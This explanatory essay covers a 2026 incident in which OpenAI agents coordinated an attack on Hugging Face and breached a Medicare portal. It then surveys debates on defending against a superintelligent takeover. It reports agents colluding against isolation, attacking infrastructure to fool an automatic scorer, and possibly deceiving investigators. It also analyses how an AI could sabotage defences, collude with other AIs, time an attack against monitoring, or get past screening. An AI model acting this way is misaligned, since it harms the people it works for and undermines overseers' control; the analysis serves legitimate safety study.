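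The outside investigation of the attack also depended on AI. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought, many of them millions of words long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the model made errors they were slow to notice, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. They add that without AI, the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. If defenders rely on a misaligned AI to interpret an attack quickly, it could mislead them.

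### How close the agents came to strategy against people

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Some agents gathered information for the rest at the risk of failing their own tasks.

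The agents' aim was narrow. OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit flaws in software, and the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by the permitted method. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Whenever their written reasoning discussed falsifying records, the purpose was to fool the scorer, not people. Adrien Carreira, one of Hugging Face's investigators, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

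Some agents were also at fault. They wrote that the activity was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the other agents. The LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

The agents' behavior fell short of the covert phase in Bostrom's takeover scenario. They coordinated over several days, which showed more strategic depth than most people expected of such systems, but their plans took little account of the people who might stop them. They crashed a server, left investigators 1.2 million message entries, and did not try to disguise their reasoning. An AI trying to avoid notice would probably take longer to find, so the response times in the table at the start are likely to be optimistic for that case.

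The conditions of the tests also made trouble more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models ran under reduced safeguards because the company wanted to measure what they could do. The company launched tens of thousands of agents at once and let some work for days. OpenAI's technical report says that a model can be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, though this figure comes from a test the company itself designed after the attack. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had only a research question, not an impossible hacking task.

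Test conditions also made the incidents easier to investigate. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach two months after it happened because it had kept the agent's records. If an AI were running on stolen computers, its developer would not have those records.

Outsiders have confirmed much less about the response than about the agents. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or the effectiveness of its safeguards, and its terms let the company remove confidential material. A commenter on LessWrong argued that AI companies should give investigators the access and independence that accident investigators have. Sources outside OpenAI support the dates of Hugging Face's announcement and the Australian emails, but OpenAI is the only source for its internal alerts.

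### Laws that take effect in 2027 and 2028

AI laws take much longer than any of these responses. The last column of the table below shows how much the length of tasks AI can do would grow between the Hugging Face attack and each date if the measured trend of doubling about every four months continued.

| Rule | Takes effect | Growth in task length since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission can enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 1.1 times |
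| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 2.7 times |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | 18 times |
| Audits under Illinois's SB 315 | 2028 | At least 21 times |
| EU duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 72 times |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Its duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026, but a new law postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For uses such as hiring, the delay is 16 months, or four doublings at one every four months.

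A legal duty to report incidents applies equally to weak and strong systems, whereas a list of dangerous abilities may be out of date when it takes effect. The RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. If a similar rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have told the government roughly 26 days sooner. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, because the deadline runs only from when a company knows that something has happened.

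What a rule covers can matter more than how quickly institutions respond. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't cover models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Australia's government acted quickly while alarm over OpenAI's breach was fresh. On 10 November, two months after OpenAI's email, it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports. The recommendations include deadlines for reporting incidents and a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent them, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. But the review created no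 reporting duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Officials do not expect OpenAI to be penalised, since the breach broke no existing law.

The United States government acted sooner by using a voluntary accord instead of passing a law. On 29 September, 80 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but no court can enforce the accord. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies are to police themselves.

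### Slowing the technology down

Some people inside the industry want to slow AI development so that institutions have time to respond. AI Impacts compares the problem to stopping a car. At half the speed, a car travels half as far before the driver reacts and needs a quarter of the distance to brake, so slowing down helps even if the driver reacts no faster.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that his company had, on its own, delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch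 Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Employees have gone further than their executives. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. In October, current and recently departed employees of AI companies testified to New York's city council about the risks, KSAT reported. They know the systems better than most officials do, but their warnings concern future AI, so the incidents of 2026 can't confirm them.

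In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the attack's three investigators, called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get. Barak had predicted that AI would fail visibly at smaller scales before it could do great harm, and it did so in July. Developers responded as he would have hoped, by changing their monitoring and pausing their training. But OpenAI had received smaller warnings in May and June, and it reacted fully only after its agents had attacked another company.

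Outside evaluation, the least demanding of Amodei's three proposals, has begun. In November OpenAI opened a pilot programme that will give METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed beforehand, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Evaluators may notice a problem sooner, but only the other two proposals would slow anything down, and both need rivals to agree.

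## Whether defences built in advance could hold against a superintelligence

Companies that want to slow AI development need their rivals to agree, but a government can harden its power grid or clean the air in its schools without such agreement. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in detail that enough preparation of this kind would let people withstand an attack too fast for them to react to.

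In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors.

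Buterin expects slower progress but accepts the scenario's timeline for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though medicine in the scenario cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

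### Germs, hacking and persuasion

Against an airborne disease, Buterin would combine several measures. As rough guesses, he suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four, tests that tell people at once to isolate by three, and a general boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together they give

$$\frac{R_0}{4 \times 3 \times 1.5} = \frac{R_0}{18}$$

Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an *R*₀ of about 12 to 18, so it would stop spreading. But the margin is thin. If an attacker designed a germ that the tests missed, the reduction would be only sixfold, and a germ as contagious as measles would still infect two or three people per case. Buterin therefore emphasises sequencing that flags any unfamiliar virus in the environment.

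On hacking, he expects defenders to win eventually, because a developer with a good enough bug-finding AI can run it before releasing a program. He concedes that bugs will remain where nobody can say exactly what a program should do, and in software where security matters little. He thinks neither exception covers the systems that keep people alive. But in 2017, NHS hospitals depended on their computers and still left a known flaw unpatched, which is a reason for doubt.

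There is better evidence that very secure software is possible. In 2009 Australian researchers proved mathematically that seL4, the small core of an operating system, meets its specification. A Pentagon research programme later put it on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers control of one part of the onboard computer. The hackers could not break into the rest of it. But the proof covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code and took about 20 person-years, while an ordinary operating system has tens of millions of lines. The proof also assumes that the chip works as described, which is why Buterin wants hardware that people can verify.

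He proposes that people defend against persuasion by running an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and checks what others tell them. Perhaps only politicians, civil servants and a few others with direct power would need to have one in time. An assistant that checked claims as fast as they arrived might offset the speed and volume that gave the AI its advantage in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, though they did not test such an assistant.

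Buterin calls each kind of attack "far from a slam dunk" and doesn't claim that people would win cleanly. He argues that a high chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He names three conditions for this: local authorities rather than Consensus-1 must run physical security in much of the world, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

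### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025) replied on LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In his scenario, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late, so there is no trustworthy second-strongest AI to install the lamps. The leading companies absorb or crush their competitors, and misaligned AIs then develop almost every new technology.

The AI researcher Abram Demski added that these AIs could fail to produce any defence that would block their own takeover, or could produce a poor one. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

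Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, doubted that an AI could hold back so much without being detected. The company could ask it for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts listed a great idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence of misalignment and could train the AI to stop holding back.

Kokotajlo thought an AI could avoid suspicion by visibly working on every defence except the ones that mattered. He compared it to OpenAI. Outsiders might want the company to put much stronger limits on its own power, but he argued that its failure to do so proves nothing, because people disagree about what it ought to do. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, replied that a company's whole staff has far more influence over its AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if all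 the staff distrusted the AI, but he had imagined leaders who trusted it.

Davidson's test is also limited because human experts can notice an omission only if they could have thought of the missing idea themselves. Training the AI against the omissions they notice might teach it to hold back only ideas that no human would list. The problem already exists, since the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to rely on a model that had taken part in it.

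Defences built early escape most of this objection. An AI that does not yet exist cannot sabotage the design of a filter that a school installs this year. But people would have to do the work while the danger still seemed distant, and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that they would. Without having read Buterin's essay, he asked why nobody had built, in advance, an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions some users develop in long conversations with chatbots. He also complained that even COVID-19 had not ended laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. The American government had ordered a pause in its funding for some of that research two months earlier, but this was five years after the pandemic began.

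### Surviving an attack and winning a war

Kokotajlo agreed with the essay that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, that real events would probably be messier than his story, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defence. But he argued that preventing a sudden, total victory might not stop the AI from winning the war that followed. Even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it would still face an army of robots and drones from factories in the United States and China, whose economies Consensus-1 would control.

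Buterin wants defences that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") instead of hunting down attackers, because an AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo answered that society deals with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thinks the most important protection is for the most powerful AIs at any time to be aligned.

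They also disagreed about how far behind a defender could be and still win. Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned one would lose, because the misaligned AI might think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Even then, he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months.

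Davidson thought six months was short compared with the years that large physical projects take. Factories and robot armies are slow to build, so the AI would need time as well. That seems right for a war fought with machines, but in a biological attack the slowness of large projects could hurt the defenders. They might want to clean the air in nearly six million commercial buildings in the United States alone, while the attacker in the scenario needs a dozen releases. Davidson's point is therefore a better argument for starting early than for catching up later.

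### Whether several AIs would act together

Finnveden expected that if there were many powerful AIs and all of them were misaligned, they would have both the motive and the ability to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Having many AIs might protect people if the AIs opposed one another instead.

Davidson asked why every AI would choose that deal. One could inform on the others for a reward, which people could promise through courts and contracts that they have reasons to respect. AIs plotting to break the law would have less reason to trust each other's promises. Another participant suggested that an AI might prefer a bargain with people that gave it most of the universe's resources to a bargain with two other AIs that gave it a third.

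This hope depends on how independently the AIs decide. If five AIs each had an independent 20% chance of informing, at least one would do so about two times in three. If similar training made them all reason alike, the chance that any of them informed could be close to 20%.

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that people could never enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed them. Finnveden thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. He also doubted that people could judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. Davidson answered that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of a company's computers.

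The attack on Hugging Face is relevant to part of this question. Some of OpenAI's agents joined it despite calling it unethical, and at least one declined. But the agents all came from one company, and nobody had offered them a reward for reporting the attack.

### Preparing without knowing what AI will become

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour preparation, but for a different reason. In Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread slowly and that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk whose true probability may be zero. They want most defences to sit outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but email filters and secure browsers still protect people from fraud. They expect the same measures to help against a misaligned AI.

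Because experts won't agree about the future, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning action now that will limit the damage from later shocks. They sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building knowledge and skill, for example through research on risks and more technical experts in government
- measures that help whatever AI becomes, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to use AI
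- measures that help if AI is an ordinary technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control, such as releasing powerful models openly

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies and would pursue the last one cautiously. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

In the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues agree that outside controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they buy time. For much stronger AI, they borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, that a good password is enough unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case nothing is. Ordinary security assumes that you can fully trust some of your tools, that no enemy will spend a state's resources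 on you, and that the law will outlast the criminal. A hostile superintelligence could make all three assumptions false.

The joke exaggerates what states can do, as Ukraine's defenders showed when they stopped Sandworm in April 2022. But Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on AI staying near human ability in important areas. They predicted that it would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Since then, an AI has won the Metaculus Cup, and another has out-argued champion debaters. Both results make the prediction a weaker basis for confidence, though neither refutes it. The forecasting win may owe more to speed than judgement, and the debates did not ask anyone to act against their own interests.

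MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion, and in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* they ask which preparations people can leave to future AI. They accept that some can wait. For example, it makes little sense to invest more in searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster. Other work can't wait, because the danger may arrive before any AI that can help, or because negotiating treaties and training officials takes years. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China might each accept a guaranteed 20% of the benefits today, but a country that already had superintelligence would have no reason to share.

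Their list includes germ-killing far-ultraviolet lamps, stocks of protective equipment and systems for tracking new pathogens. They also want governments to let civil servants use the best AI tools, and to agree in advance on what will count as the start of the explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. That point may not be far off, judging by Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026, though the figure measures something slightly different and the company rated its own work.

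Most of these steps are small relative to the harm they might prevent, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to buying home insurance before there is any sign of fire. But they were writing mainly about challenges other than misalignment, and a civil servant who depends on an AI adviser is better prepared only if the adviser is honest.

### An opponent that chooses the gap

Most of the successes of standing defences came against threats that do not plan. Earthquakes and stop orders, for example, do not search for gaps in seismograph networks or trading pauses. The virus that causes COVID-19 mutated only by chance, and took about two years to overwhelm contact tracing in South Korea and Taiwan. Sandworm, which can plan, needed six months to get around Ukraine's defences, and OpenAI's agents got around a repair in about a day. These defences were too different for the times to show a trend,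 but they are consistent with the idea that defences fail sooner against threats that plan.

Planning also changes what a good record means. Suppose there are *n* separate ways to cripple a society, and defenders have closed each one with probability *c*. A threat that arrives by one route at random gets through with probability 1 − *c*. An attacker that can examine every route first finds at least one open with probability

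$$1 - c^n$$

| Chance that each route is closed | Random threat gets through | Attacker with 20 routes to choose from | Attacker with 100 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

A defence that has stopped 99 out of 100 natural accidents could fail most of the time against an opponent that searches for its weak point. This is a version of the chess argument, in which finding a flaw in one plan does not protect against a better planner. Viliam, a LessWrong commenter, applied it to Buterin's filters, suggesting that an AI could design a virus together with a filter that stops everything except that virus. The AI could also make people who prepare look ridiculous, and poison the water at the same time.

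The formula assumes that the attacker sees every gap and needs only one, but taking over the world may require breaching many separate defences. If 50 regions had independent defences, and an attack had a 90% chance of succeeding against each, it would succeed everywhere only about once in 200 tries. This is the strongest form of Buterin's case for deterrence, and it explains why he cares so much about local control. If all 50 regions bought the same system from the same supplier, a single flaw could expose all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about the worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many computers ran Windows. Kokotajlo's objection still applies, because an AI that controlled 45 regions could conquer the other five later.

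### Blocking whole classes of attack

Broad defences help because they reduce the number of possible routes of attack. A patch closes one flaw, but a filter that catches small particles works even against unknown airborne germs. Gruetzemacher applies this idea to AI. He separates scenarios in which people could regain control with extreme losses from those in which they could not regain it at all, and wants preparation to turn the second kind into the first. He argues that people need not outsmart a superintelligence if their defences rest on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. He suggests hardware that makes autonomous machines accept only cryptographically signed orders, and physical switches that let people shut down energy infrastructure.

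Cryptography shows how well a defence built in advance can hold against a much faster attacker. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and one 10 million times faster would still need about a million years. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have no shortcut, so a superintelligence might find one. But it would more likely steal the key, exploit a flaw in the device that uses it, or persuade someone with the authority to approve what it wants.

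Gruetzemacher builds on research at RAND that aims for this result. If better routes are closed, the AI has to rely on persuasion, which often fails and which people may report. Requiring two signatures makes persuasion harder, because an AI that could talk one guard in five into helping would win over two independent guards only one time in 25. But if thousands of sites used the same rule, the AI would still get into some of them.

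Some broad defences also create new ways to attack. Buterin imagines a wearable device that prints medicines and injects them as soon as a new germ appears. Anyone who hacked it could inject a poison, a risk an ordinary air filter avoids because it has no software. He also admits that his biological measures don't cover insect-sized drones or "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. He thinks neither would give the AI a sudden, clean victory.

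*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, goes further, arguing that at least one new technology will almost certainly be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. That near-certainty is a judgement, since no one can calculate the probability of a weapon that nobody has imagined. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage first, for example before AI has secured every important computer system. The proposal concludes that people should not build superintelligence yet. Buterin also favours slowing down, since every extra year gives defenders more time.

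### When an attacker would wait

Deterrence may only postpone an attack. Suppose an AI's attack would have a 50% chance of success now and a 55% chance next month, and people have a 2% chance of discovering and stopping the AI in the meantime. Waiting gives it about a 54% chance, so it waits. Its defenders gain from the delay only if they improve faster than it does.

If the monthly risk of discovery were above about 9%, the AI would do better to attack at once. Better monitoring could therefore provoke an earlier attack, though by a weaker AI that was more likely to fail. People would usually prefer that to a later attack that was certain to succeed, but it would still be a catastrophe for its victims. An AI might instead prefer to make a deal, as Davidson hoped.

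### Whether there will be warning

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith explains that warning shots are likely because weaker AIs are easier to stop and worse at predicting when people will catch them. Early systems might lie, break out of closed environments, access things without permission or interfere with their own rewards. OpenAI's agents did several of these things in 2026.

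Carlsmith thought it too optimistic to rely on such warnings, even if AI progressed gradually. Noticing a problem does not solve it, and some fixes only hide it. If developers punish an AI for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect. As AIs become better strategists, they should also make fewer visible mistakes, whether or not they become safer. He added that AIs might misbehave openly for only a very short time, because an AI that understands why power is useful may soon understand why it should not get caught.

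This makes a lack of incidents hard to interpret. If incidents like those of 2026 become rare, OpenAI's new safeguards may have worked, or its models may have learned to evade them. Carlsmith notes that people's ability to detect bad behaviour can improve too, so fewer incidents would be more reassuring if developers could also inspect what a model was planning.

Some developers may go ahead even when everyone understands the danger. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at high levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus formed in the 1980s, yet the problem continues to grow. But he points out that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace, which might bring a quicker response.

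*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of the race to build advanced AI. In the model, a warning shot has little effect unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, and under some conditions it speeds up the race. It could help if it led governments to make developers liable for harm or to require the winner to share its profits. By that standard, the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 changed little. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could matter more if the state wins.

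### What people have built so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make society resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Its examples include plans for responding to cyberattacks, media literacy programmes, and screening by DNA manufacturers for orders that include genetic material from dangerous organisms.

Researchers led by Microsoft tested the screening software in a study published in 2025. They used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that their genetic sequences looked unfamiliar, without physically making any of them. Many of the designs got past the software. After the developers updated it, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. That would stop most criminals who tried a single design, but an AI with its own copy of the software could keep testing designs until it found one that the software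 missed.
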